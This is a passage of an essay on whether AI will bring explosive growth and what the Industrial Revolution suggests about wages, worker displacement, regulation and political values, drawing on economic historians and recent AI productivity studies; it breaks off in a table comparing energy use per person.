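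Hassabis told his Stanford audience that he was astounded by sceptical economists who ask where AI appears in GDP. Their question is reasonable, because without some measure of output nobody could tell in 2036 whether he had been right. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he told a podcast interviewer that AI was "a bit overhyped" for the next year but underappreciated over about ten years. Weak GDP figures today are therefore compatible with his forecast.

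### The case for explosive growth

Growth of 30% a year, a common threshold for "explosive growth", would double the world economy in under three years. Some economists think this is possible, based on extrapolations from the pattern of past growth or models of what happens when machines do research.

The economist Robin Hanson divides history into a series of growth modes. He estimates that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Growth sped up by a factor of roughly 250 in the transition to farming and 60 in the transition to industry. Another speedup in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But this extrapolates from two past transitions, and the size of the first depends on guesses about prehistoric populations.

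Other researchers see one long acceleration where Hanson sees separate modes. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) compares the size of the world economy with the time it took to double. By its own "very crude analysis", the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the earlier trend. A feedback loop could explain this, in which more food supported more people, who had more ideas, some of which produced more food. DeLong's index broadly fits the pattern, with progress rising from 0.005% a year among early farmers to 0.06% in the Iron Age, although it nearly stopped between about 150 and 800 CE.

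The loop weakened once richer families began to have fewer children. Extra output stopped producing extra people, and growth in the leading economies has since stayed fairly steady instead of accelerating. Tom Davidson, who published a model of the process with Open Philanthropy in 2023, argues that AI could restore the loop. Output would pay for computers to run AI researchers, whose discoveries would raise output. In April 2026 he and three co-authors worked out general conditions under which automated research leads to explosive growth.

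Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build on that work and try to quantify it. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less computing to reach a given level of ability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model as capable as 2019's GPT-2 by a factor of 700.

Every discovery affects the next one. It may give researchers better tools, or it may use up one of the easier ideas. Suppose that efficiency rises by 1% while the number of researchers and computers stays the same. The percentage change in the amount of new progress then decides what happens:

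- If it is below 1%, growth slows down as technology advances.
- If it is exactly 1%, growth stays at a constant rate.
- If it is above 1%, growth keeps accelerating without any added people or machines.

Economists who have studied industries from farming to semiconductors find values well below 1%, which is why those industries need more and more researchers to keep improving. AI adds another route. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and capable models help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product:

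*return on research × research effort gained from more capable AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1*

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate the return on research at about 1 and the capability gained from better algorithms at about 6.5. The remaining term must therefore exceed 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

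When algorithms become twice as efficient, the index rises by about 4.5 points. New ideas have then become harder to find, so research effort must roughly double to keep progress at its previous rate. A gain of 15% per point compounds to nearly a doubling over 4.5 points.

The actual gain per point seems to be smaller. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers estimated that Claude, its AI model, had made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain. A fourfold improvement over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, and they conclude that AI does not yet contribute enough to its own development for progress to accelerate on its own. They also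 expect the gain per point to rise.

The 15% threshold is uncertain, so the reported 9% gain may not fall short of it. The return on research is calculated by assuming that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that it grows tenfold. Changing that figure alone lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the reported gain would exceed. Faster growth in research inputs raises the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation also leaves out the slower loop in which AI earns revenue that pays for more chips. Including it would make the threshold easier to reach.

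Even if AI research accelerated, the rest of the economy might not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from broad ones that most industries would pay for. Narrow capabilities are enough for AI to speed up AI research. These capabilities tend to involve tasks where a computer can check the answer quickly, and Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to such tasks is more likely in the near term. Mathematics and software could then advance rapidly while GDP grew at an ordinary rate.

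### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the opposing view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from adopting those products and reorganising work around them. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but hospitals, courts and banks adopt new tools much more slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, as electricity did.

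The economic historian Paul David gave the classic account of that delay in 1990. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts and belts throughout the building. Many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little.

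The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required new factories, and few owners would scrap a working one early. American manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's power stations opened.

Computers followed a similar course. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s. Kishtainy notes that computing still brought faster and larger gains than early steam. He suggests that if AI follows the pattern of computing, its effects may arrive sooner than those of earlier general-purpose technologies, though they may not match the most optimistic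 forecasts.

The delay between inventing a useful machine and seeing it raise national productivity seems to be getting shorter, from about sixty years for steam to forty for electricity and perhaps twenty or thirty for computers. Each number depends on the choice of starting date, and three cases are too few to establish a general rule. But they are evidence against assuming that the gain comes immediately.

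### Which delays could AI remove?

The two sides disagree about whether AI will be able to do the slow work itself. A factory owner in 1900 needed architects, electricians and retrained staff before electric motors paid off. If AI could redesign a business and then do most of its work, the business would not have to wait for people with scarce skills. Davidson's loop speeds up in the same way, because AI would replace the human researchers who now limit it.

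Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the delay has causes that a more intelligent machine would not remove. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however clever its designers are. Regulators and customers also want evidence that a system works outside the laboratory, which people can gather only by using it.

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that don't improve limit how much the whole can speed up. This applies to AI research too. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI nearly eliminates the computing needed for one of them. The total falls by almost half, but it can't fall further unless the other process also improves. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which looks like the start of an explosion until the unimproved process limits further progress.

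AI research may have several bottlenecks of this kind. New algorithms need testing, and about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Many recent improvements also bring their full benefit only in very large models. If that continues, a thousand automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would find better algorithms that nobody had enough computing power to use.

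Much of the economy outside the laboratory is physical. Kishtainy writes that machines would have to take over work such as cutting hair and soothing crying toddlers before the economy could run without people. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who tested whether the economy was approaching a singularity, in which machines improve themselves and growth accelerates without limit. Nordhaus found that most of the conditions for a singularity were far from being met. His data predate the recent advances in AI, so his tests are better evidence about the physical economy than about how quickly software can improve.

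Politics can be a bottleneck too. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Makrehchi proposes tracking such limits. He would regard AI as an ordinary technology as long as computing power, energy and data constrain it and institutions adapt within years. If systems began to improve their own training without human oversight, or overwhelmed labour markets within months, he would see that as evidence of a break with the past.

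### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Change is fast inside AI companies. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. The length of task that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Global AI computing capacity also doubles about every seven months, and the revenue of leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

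Lines of code measure activity more than value, and people judge their own productivity poorly. In a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. In a May 2026 METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Models have improved a great deal since the experiment, so AI may well help these workers now, but a survey cannot show how much.

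According to Cunningham and colleagues, in tests of AI research, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem but often fail at complex debugging. One would expect this uneven pattern if narrow capabilities were advancing first.

AI has had a much less visible effect across the wider economy. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives for a 2026 paper, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. National accounts may miss some of the benefit. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots, and the total was substantially higher than the revenue companies collected from them. Even so, that benefit is far smaller than the gains from a world economy that doubles every three years.

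The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or slightly under 0.5% a year. That is tiny compared with forecasts of explosive growth, but it is almost exactly the rate at which British income per head grew between 1700 and 1870.

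## Did workers gain from the Industrial Revolution, and would they gain from AI?

British workers were clearly better off in 1900 than their great-grandparents had been in 1780. Economic historians broadly agree that real wages (what wages could buy) had hardly risen by 1815. They disagree about the next few decades, and about how much of the growth went to employers. Writers on AI often cite this period as evidence that workers may wait generations to benefit from a new technology.

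### Engels' pause

In *Engels' pause*, the paper that gave the delay its name, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) compared output per worker in Britain with the average real wage. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Wages had therefore mostly caught up by 1900, when output per worker was about 2.8 times its 1780 level and the real wage about 2.5 times.

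The worst period was 1800 to 1830, when wages did not grow. On Allen's figures, labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about 50% by the mid-nineteenth, while the share going to profits rose from 20% to over 40%.

Allen thinks that technical progress caused the pause in wage growth and that investment ended it. In his model, new technology makes workers more productive but needs a great deal of capital, and for several decades there was too little. New machines made capital more valuable, and the rate of profit rose from about 10% to more than 20%. Owners saved and invested part of their profits. Once investment had caught up, around the middle of the century, wages rose in line with productivity.

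This explanation is less reassuring about AI than about steam. Companies that bought more spindles and locomotives needed more people to run them. If a company can spend its profits on AI systems that work without people, further investment may not increase the demand for workers, and the process that ended Allen's pause would not happen again.

Nicholas Crafts, whose growth estimates Allen had used, thought the pause was much smaller. In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2020), he recalculated the rise in output per worker by Allen's method and got 39% instead of 46%. The 12% for wages comes from an index by Charles Feinstein, and Allen's revision of that index gives 18%. Using newer estimates of national output, Crafts found that output per worker rose by about 16% between 1770 and 1820 and real wages by about 12%. The gap widened after 1820, but by 1840 output per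 worker had risen 1.6 times as much as wages since 1770, compared with the 3.8 times implied by the earlier figures of 46% and 12%.

Crafts also denied that employers had gained at the expense of workers' share of national income. That share depends on wages relative to the price of everything the country produces:

*labour's share = (money wage ÷ price of national output) ÷ output per worker*

Living standards depend instead on the price of what workers buy. British cotton goods, many of them exported, became much cheaper, but workers spent most of their money on food, so the two sets of prices diverged. Crafts calculated that labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. Allen's figures show it falling to 44.4%. Crafts agreed that profits took a growing share, but found that the increase came out of landowners' share.

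The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, uses such findings to argue against pessimism about AI. It publicised Crafts's figures soon after they appeared (ITIF, 2020). In a 2025 essay, *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, ITIF denies that the average worker waited fifty years for a pay rise. It blames war debts and bad harvests for some of the hardship, and adds that growth was too slow to provide much new output for anyone to capture.

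The evidence for slow growth is good, but it also weakens the essay's optimism. If there was little to share before 1830, the period is not evidence that workers quickly receive their part of a large gain. A rise of 12% in fifty years is only about 0.2% a year. The essay also objects to the term "Engels' pause" because of the harm done in the name of Engels and Marx, but Allen coined it and based his case on modern statistics.

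### Prices, occupations and families

Historians have produced very different estimates of how much real wages rose between 1780 and 1840. The highest comes from Gregory Clark, who began with the pay of building workers in Clark (2005), *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*. Crafts compares a later version of Clark's series with three others:

| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 | Main feature |
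|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% | Average earnings of manual workers |
| Allen | 18% | Feinstein's money wages with revised prices |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | Pay of workers hired by the year |
| Clark | 46.5% | Separate series for both wages and prices |

Clark's wage series is the only one that grew faster than output per worker, and most of his disagreement with Feinstein and Allen comes from different price estimates. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, reviewed the rival series and found that Clark and Feinstein have remarkably similar money wages. All three series show stagnant real wages up to 1815, but from 1815 to 1851 real wages rise by 51% in Clark's series, 21% in Feinstein's and 25% in Allen's.

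Much of this gap comes from the price of bread. Clark estimates it from the price of wheat, because he suspects bakers were selling worse loaves. Allen uses what customers paid for a standard loaf whose quality the law defined. The weight given to bread also matters. Clark's 2005 index made it 18.5% of a working family's spending, while Feinstein put bread and flour at about 30%. Clark later moved closer to Feinstein's figure. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's index because it relies more on prices people actually paid. Allen adopted Clark's rent figures for the same reason.

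A national average, even an accurate one, can also be a poor guide to a worker's prospects, because wages in different occupations can move in opposite directions. Builders' money wages rose during the first two decades of the nineteenth century, while handloom weavers' wages fell by more than half.

Most wage series record what men earned, but many families also depended on the earnings of women and children. *Beyond the male breadwinner* (Horrell, Humphries and Weisdorf, 2021) models the finances of different kinds of family from marriage to old age. During the Industrial Revolution, a couple with a moderate number of children could manage without sending them out to work, provided both parents stayed healthy and employed. If the father died, left or lost his job, the children often had to earn. Children in very large families, which became more common, often had to earn too. According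 to the journal version, living standards rose after 1700 for small, unbroken families, while large or broken ones relied on child labour and poor relief until about 1830.

Population growth, rather than machines, may explain part of the pause in wage growth. *When Did Growth Begin*, a study of English productivity from 1250 to 1870, attributes stagnant wages to a rapidly growing population. Crafts notes that population growth rose from about 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, an increase that in earlier centuries would have cut real wages by about a quarter. On this view, industrialisation prevented a fall in wages even though it did little to raise them. Population now grows slowly in rich countries, but AI that could do people's jobs might affect wages much as a large increase in the number of workers would.

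### Spinners, weavers and Ricardo's change of mind

Machinery both greatly helped and greatly harmed cotton workers. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours. Crompton's mule reduced this to 2,000 hours around 1780, and power-assisted mules reduced it to 300 by about 1795. As yarn became cheaper, the number of handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. In 1806 they earned about one pound (240 old pence) a week, twice the pay of a cotton factory worker.

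By 1820 a weaver's weekly pay had fallen to 99 pence, while factory workers still earned about 124. (MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* puts the weavers' shortfall at 25%, but these wages imply 20%.) A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaging flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The committee was responding to petitions from weavers, who had reason to stress their troubles, but employers' piece rates show a similar collapse.

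Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse to the power loom, but the timing fits only partly. Piece rates for muslin at Bolton had been falling since 1800, yet Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. In 1820, 11,000 people wove in factories and 240,000 wove by hand. Power looms were up to seven and a half times as fast as handlooms only by the mid-1820s.

Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, and thousands of people, including former spinners, had taken it up. This influx probably explains much of the early fall in pay, and the power loom then prevented pay from recovering. The number of handloom weavers stayed at 240,000 until 1831 and fell to 40,000 by 1850. People displaced by AI could likewise push down pay in trades that are easy to enter, even if AI has barely affected those trades.

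Weavers had few other jobs to turn to. Cotton factories did not expand quickly enough to absorb them until the 1820s, and no other industry near Manchester was booming. Some weavers also refused factory work for as long as they could. The historian E. P. Thompson described how weaving families had worked together at home and chosen their own hours, whereas factory hands worked under constant supervision. Wage figures don't measure this loss of independence.

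In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy*, in which he said his opinion had changed considerably. He wrote in a letter that year that if machines could do all the work people did, "there would be no demand for labor".

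Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably persuaded Ricardo. He had rejected a similar argument from the writer John Barton in 1817, but by 1819 he sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief. Weavers' discontent also contributed to the Manchester demonstration that troops broke up in August 1819 in the Peterloo Massacre. This evidence is circumstantial, and the economic historian Joel Mokyr and his colleagues think Ricardo still expected higher productivity to raise the demand for labour eventually.

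Acemoglu and Johnson treat the mechanisation of spinning as relatively good for workers, because the growth of weaving created so many jobs. The women who had spun by hand may have disagreed, since a widow who spun wool in Essex could not easily move to Lancashire and become a weaver. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider, in *Stranded spinsters*, call the destruction of hand spinning an earlier and more significant case of technological unemployment than that of the weavers. They think historians neglected it because the spinners were almost all women and children who worked at home with simple equipment.

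Historians still dispute how much these women had earned. Allen argues that rising pay for hand spinners made spinning machines worth inventing in Britain. Humphries and Schneider (2019) challenge this in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* with records of spinners' wages and output, which they take to show low pay. Allen (2020) replied in *Spinning their wheels* that their data provide little evidence about the incentive to mechanise. The spinners lost a fairly good income if Allen is right, or a poor one that their families may still have needed badly if Humphries and Schneider are right.

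### When machines raise wages

A machine can raise output per worker without giving employers a reason to raise wages. Suppose ten people make 100 shirts a day, and a new machine lets two people make 200. Average output rises from 10 shirts per worker to 100. But if a third worker would add nothing, the owner has no use for the other eight. Wages depend on how much an additional worker would add to output, which economists call marginal productivity. Automation can lower marginal productivity even as average output per worker rises.

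Acemoglu and Johnson describe several ways in which workers may still benefit:

- Cheaper production may increase sales so much that the industry needs more people for the tasks machines can't do.
- Other industries may hire more, as weaving did when yarn became cheap.
- New technology may create tasks that did not exist before, such as maintaining locomotives or designing machine parts.

They regard new tasks as the most powerful of these, and find few in Britain before the railways of the 1830s. By the time power looms spread, machines already did most of the spinning, so cheaper weaving could not create a boom in spinning jobs like the earlier one in weaving.

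They argue that workers need to be able to bargain, as well as demand for their labour, in order to gain. Early factory owners agreed with each other not to hire people who had left another local employer, while the law prevented workers from joining together to ask for more. After about 1850, new tasks in railways and heavy industry coincided with stronger unions and wider voting rights, and wages rose with productivity.

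Because these changes came together, it is hard to tell from the British record how much each contributed. Allen's model produces the same recovery from investment alone, without unions or new laws. Acemoglu and Johnson's conditions are therefore a reasonable explanation, but British history from 1800 to 1900 does not prove that wages would have stayed low without bargaining power. Acemoglu and Johnson recommend AI tools that give people better information and let them do new kinds of work. They warn that using AI mainly for automation and surveillance could be as bad for workers as the early factories were, or worse.

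### Machine-breakers and the state

In 1811 framework knitters in Nottinghamshire began smashing knitting frames in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. Wool finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire followed with their own "Luddite" attacks. Many Luddites objected less to machinery itself than to how employers used it, for instance to make shoddy stockings with cheap labour.

The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities in York hanged 17 men in January 1813. Ministers were fighting a war with Napoleon and feared a revolution like the French one at home. They also wanted to protect property and an industry that earned much of the country's export income.

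The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey puts this repression at the centre of *The Technology Trap* (2019). Before the eighteenth century, governments had often sided with workers. Elizabeth I is said to have refused William Lee a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because it would ruin hand knitters. Frey's "trap" is the poverty that results when people who would lose from labour-saving machines, or rulers who fear those people, can block the machines. Britain escaped because manufacturers and merchants had gained political influence, the country would have lost ground to other countries without machines, and few of the people who lost their livelihoods could vote.

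Frey concludes that workers who expect to lose from AI could now use their votes to obstruct it. Crafts objects to the numbers Frey uses, Allen's 46% and 12%. But Frey's political argument doesn't depend on the national average, because people can riot over what happens in their own trade or village.

The "Captain Swing" riots are better evidence of this than the Luddites. Threshing grain by hand had given farm labourers winter work, and farmers were replacing them with machines. Labourers staged 3,000 riots between the summers of 1830 and 1832, according to research quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019). They burned farmhouses, destroyed threshing machines and sent landlords threatening letters signed in the name of the mythical Captain Swing. The authorities hanged 19 people and sentenced about 500 to transportation, mostly to Australia.

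Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, collected data on where farmers had adopted threshing machines and found more riots there. Labourers in those parishes might have been angry for other reasons, so to test whether the machines caused the unrest, Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes with different soils. Threshing machines worked best on wheat, which grew well in heavy soils, so soil affected where farmers used machines but had no obvious direct effect on rioting. Parishes whose soil favoured the machines had more riots.

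Labourers rioted less where they could find other work, and more where the enclosure of common land had already impoverished them. The 2017 version of the research also reported that the spread of technology and the rate of patenting slowed for decades in areas that had rioted, though the abstract of the published article does not repeat this. If the result holds, violent protest delayed new technology even though the government defeated the protesters.

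### How long the law took to respond

Parliament's early measures weakened workers. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned them from joining together to seek higher pay or shorter hours. The ban legally applied to employers too, but the authorities did not enforce it against them. Parliament repealed the acts in 1824 but restricted union activity again the next year after a wave of strikes.

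An act of 1802 protected apprentices in cotton mills, and another in 1819 covered other children there, but mill owners often ignored both because nobody inspected the mills effectively. The Factory Act of 1833 was the first to create government inspectors. It barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and capped the workday at nine hours for those aged nine to twelve. Unions gained secure legal status only in 1871.

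| Measure | Year | Years since Arkwright's patent of 1769 |
|---|---|---|
| Combination Acts begin | 1799 | 30 |
| First act on cotton apprentices | 1802 | 33 |
| Repeal of the Combination Acts | 1824 | 55 |
| Factory Act with inspectors | 1833 | 64 |
| Trade Union Act | 1871 | 102 |

Legislators have reacted to AI much sooner. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the European Union's AI Act came into force 20 months later. Since February 2025, the act has banned most uses of AI to infer employees' emotions. Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in hiring, promotion and dismissal since January 2026. Even before ChatGPT, Illinois began regulating AI analysis of video interviews in 2020, and New York City voted in 2021 to require bias audits of automated hiring tools.

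These dates exaggerate the contrast. Arkwright's patent came near the start of mechanised spinning, while ChatGPT followed decades of AI research. A law can also take years to have any effect. The European Union planned to apply its main rules on AI in recruitment and management in August 2026, but in July it postponed them to December 2027, five years after ChatGPT appeared.

The new laws cover discrimination and surveillance but do little about who receives the gains from higher productivity. Collective bargaining has addressed that more directly. American film and television writers went on strike in May 2023, and by September they had a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. Workers in 1800 could not legally have organised such a strike. But most American private-sector employees today have no union, so few could bargain over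 AI this way.

### Workers and horses

Bargaining power helps workers only while employers need them. In the early 1980s, Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, suggested that employers might stop needing them. He thought that people's role in production would shrink as that of horses had when farmers bought tractors. The early effects of steam power were a poor guide to what would happen to horses. As Clark explains in his 2007 book *A Farewell to Alms*, railways increased the demand for horses by bringing more goods and passengers to stations, since horses carried them the rest of the way. The number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. But motor vehicles could do that work too, and by 1924 there were fewer than two million working horses.

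The usual reply to Leontief is comparative advantage, which Ricardo set out in the same book to which he later added his chapter on machinery. Someone who is worse at everything can still find work, because a more productive partner gains by specialising. Suppose that in an hour a bank of AI chips can either mark 50 essays or do research worth £1,000, while a teacher can mark 10 essays. If chips are scarce, using them to mark means giving up the research, so each essay effectively costs £20 and a school would do far better to hire the teacher.

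The argument shows that the teacher can have a job, but it doesn't determine her pay. If companies build so many chips that an extra hour of chip time costs only £10, AI can mark an essay for 20 pence. A school that cares only about cost would then pay her no more than £2 an hour. She would still have a comparative advantage in marking, but she couldn't live on that wage. The same happened to horses. There was always some price at which a farmer would have kept one, but eventually that price was less than the cost of its feed.

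The reply to Leontief therefore fails if AI can do nearly all paid work, including physical work, and is cheap and plentiful enough that running it costs less than a person needs to live on. Limits on chips, energy or robots could keep wages up for a long time, and so could tasks that customers want a human being to do, such as performing on stage or comforting a patient. Unlike horses, workers can also own shares in the machines, but this protects only those who own enough shares or whose government distributes the income from the machines.

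### Evidence on AI and jobs in 2026

Neither condition holds at present. Research has found small effects of AI on employment overall, except possibly among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford have studied American payroll records since 2025. In August 2026 they reported no widespread displacement of workers, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, was 19% below that of their peers. A year earlier, they had put the relative decline at 13%.

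This is the pattern one would expect if AI were doing the simpler tasks that companies used to give to beginners. It could also have other causes, because many of the same occupations are in the technology industry, which hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen try to account for this by comparing people within the same firms. That removes shocks that affect a whole firm equally, but not those that fall mainly on its junior programmers.

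Other researchers find much smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. In 2025 they reported no significant effect of AI chatbots on either, and could rule out average changes of more than a per cent or two. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab examined how quickly Americans were moving between kinds of work. In October 2025 they concluded that AI had caused no discernible disruption since ChatGPT's release. The executives whom Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to reduce their firms' employment by 0.7% over three years, while a separate sample of employees expected a rise of 0.5%.

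These results conflict less than they seem to. Workers in their early twenties in the most exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so even a large fall in their employment would barely change a national figure. The Danish study mostly followed people who already had jobs, so it would have missed graduates who were never hired. Its surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before AI systems could carry out long tasks by themselves.

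The Stanford researchers' first study found that employment changed more than pay. The opposite happened in handloom weaving between 1806 and 1820, when the number of weavers rose by 30% while their pay fell by more than half. Those years would have looked prosperous from employment figures alone, and anyone who looks only at wages now could miss young people who never get their first job.

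## Did industrialisation produce modern political values, or did the values come first?

The American and French declarations of rights came before large-scale industry in either country. Samuel Slater started America's first successful mechanised cotton mill, in Rhode Island, in 1790, 14 years after the Declaration of Independence. France in 1789 was mostly a country of peasants. By Robert Allen's count, it had about 900 spinning jennies when Britain had 20,000. Britain's constitutional upheaval came a century earlier, in 1688–89, when Parliament replaced James II and limited the powers of the crown.

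Factories therefore cannot have caused the first declarations of rights. They may still explain why the ideas in those declarations later won general acceptance, which took much longer. *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (Boix, 2023) traces the spread of competitive elections in which all men could vote. Before 1848, only several Swiss cantons and a few American states held them, and the American states usually let only white men vote. By 1914 about a fifth of independent countries held such elections, and women could vote on the same terms in only four. The share rose to 42% after the First World War, but dictatorship and invasion then reduced the number of such countries from 28 to 13 by 1940.

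Some historians think Enlightenment ideas helped create industry. Others think that new economic conditions made some values more useful than others, or that particular people and events decided the outcome. The disagreement matters for AI because, if values spread when they suit economic conditions, an economy run largely by machines might favour values that few people hold today.

### Enlightenment ideas and the origins of industry

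Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, has long argued that the Enlightenment helped to cause the Industrial Revolution. In *Culture vs Institutions in the Great Enrichment*, Mokyr (2024) finds it almost unbelievable that two such large changes could have happened in the same place at about the same time without being connected. The Enlightenment also began decades before the Industrial Revolution, so industry is unlikely to have produced it.

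Mokyr credits only the part of the Enlightenment concerned with applying knowledge of nature to production, which he calls the "Industrial Enlightenment". This excludes much of what Hume, Kant and Montesquieu wrote. Its programme came from the English philosopher Francis Bacon, who in the early seventeenth century had urged scholars to study nature for practical ends. Bacon's followers wanted researchers to work on problems in medicine, navigation and manufacturing, and wanted the results to reach anyone who could use them.

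For most of history, scholars (Mokyr's *savants*) had little contact with craftsmen (his *fabricants*). In eighteenth-century Britain they met in coffee houses, masonic lodges and clubs such as the Lunar Society. James Watt had close ties with two Scottish academics, Joseph Black and John Robison. Publishers also printed what craftsmen had previously taught only to their apprentices. The French *Encyclopédie* described many trades, and the French academy filled more than 13,000 pages with accounts of arts and crafts.

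The Enlightenment belief in progress, which had taken hold in large parts of Europe by 1700, encouraged these contacts. Mokyr thinks growth would have gradually stopped without them. Wider markets and finer division of labour can enrich a country, but with diminishing gains, and only new knowledge keeps growth going.

The best evidence for this view comes from local comparisons. Mokyr cites research that found more patents and exhibition prizes in British places with more scientific and technical societies, and faster technological progress in parts of France where more people had access to the *Encyclopédie*. These patterns don't settle the question, because ambitious, prosperous towns might have had more societies and more inventions anyway. Mokyr concedes that eighteenth-century scientists did not understand combustion, electricity or the nature of steel, and that much of their advice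 may have been useless to the manufacturers who paid for it.

Allen gives a different explanation in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009). British employers paid high wages by international standards and could buy cheap coal, so they had more to gain from machines that saved labour and burned fuel. He calculated that a spinning jenny would have earned its buyer about 38% a year in England and 2.5% in France, and would have lost money in India. A French inventor as clever and well read as Hargreaves would therefore have had little reason to build one. Early steam engines used so much coal that they were worth running mainly at coal mines, and Britain had the most mines.

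Allen also objects that the Enlightenment was a European movement, so it cannot by itself explain why Britain industrialised first. He examined the lives of 79 important British inventors and found that links with scientific circles were common in steam power and instrument-making but rare in textiles. Mokyr agrees that scientific knowledge was available across western Europe. He attributes Britain's lead to its craftsmen, who were unusually well trained thanks to a flexible apprenticeship system. Allen's own explanation depends on disputed evidence about wages, including what hand spinners earned.

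The two explanations can both be partly right, because high wages gave people a reason to invent machines and skilled craftsmen made it possible to build them. Neither explanation relies much on equal rights or elected government. Mokyr argues that secure property and limits on the monarch were not enough to produce a stream of inventions, and notes that inventors patented only about one in six important inventions. The political values of 1776 and 1789 came before most factories, but that doesn't mean the values led to the factories.

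The political revolutions helped industry spread. Mokyr observes that reformers carried out much of the Industrial Enlightenment's programme during the American and French revolutions. The United States Constitution gave Congress the power to grant patents, and in 1791 France passed a patent law and abolished the guilds that had controlled entry to many trades.

### Morris on energy and values

The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris argues the reverse. In Greece in 1982, he saw an old man riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him under a heavy sack. When a student asked why she wasn't riding, the man replied that she didn't have a donkey. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), Morris tries to explain why that answer seemed natural in a farming village and shocking to a visitor from Birmingham.

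Ian Morris argues that the way a society gets its energy determines how it can organise itself, and that its organisation in turn rewards certain values. He compares only attitudes towards hierarchy and violence. The table uses figures from a review of his book, *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, on the online forum LessWrong.

| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per person per day | About 5,000 kilocalories | Up to about 24,000–36,000 | About 120,000 in rich countries, give or take a factor of two |
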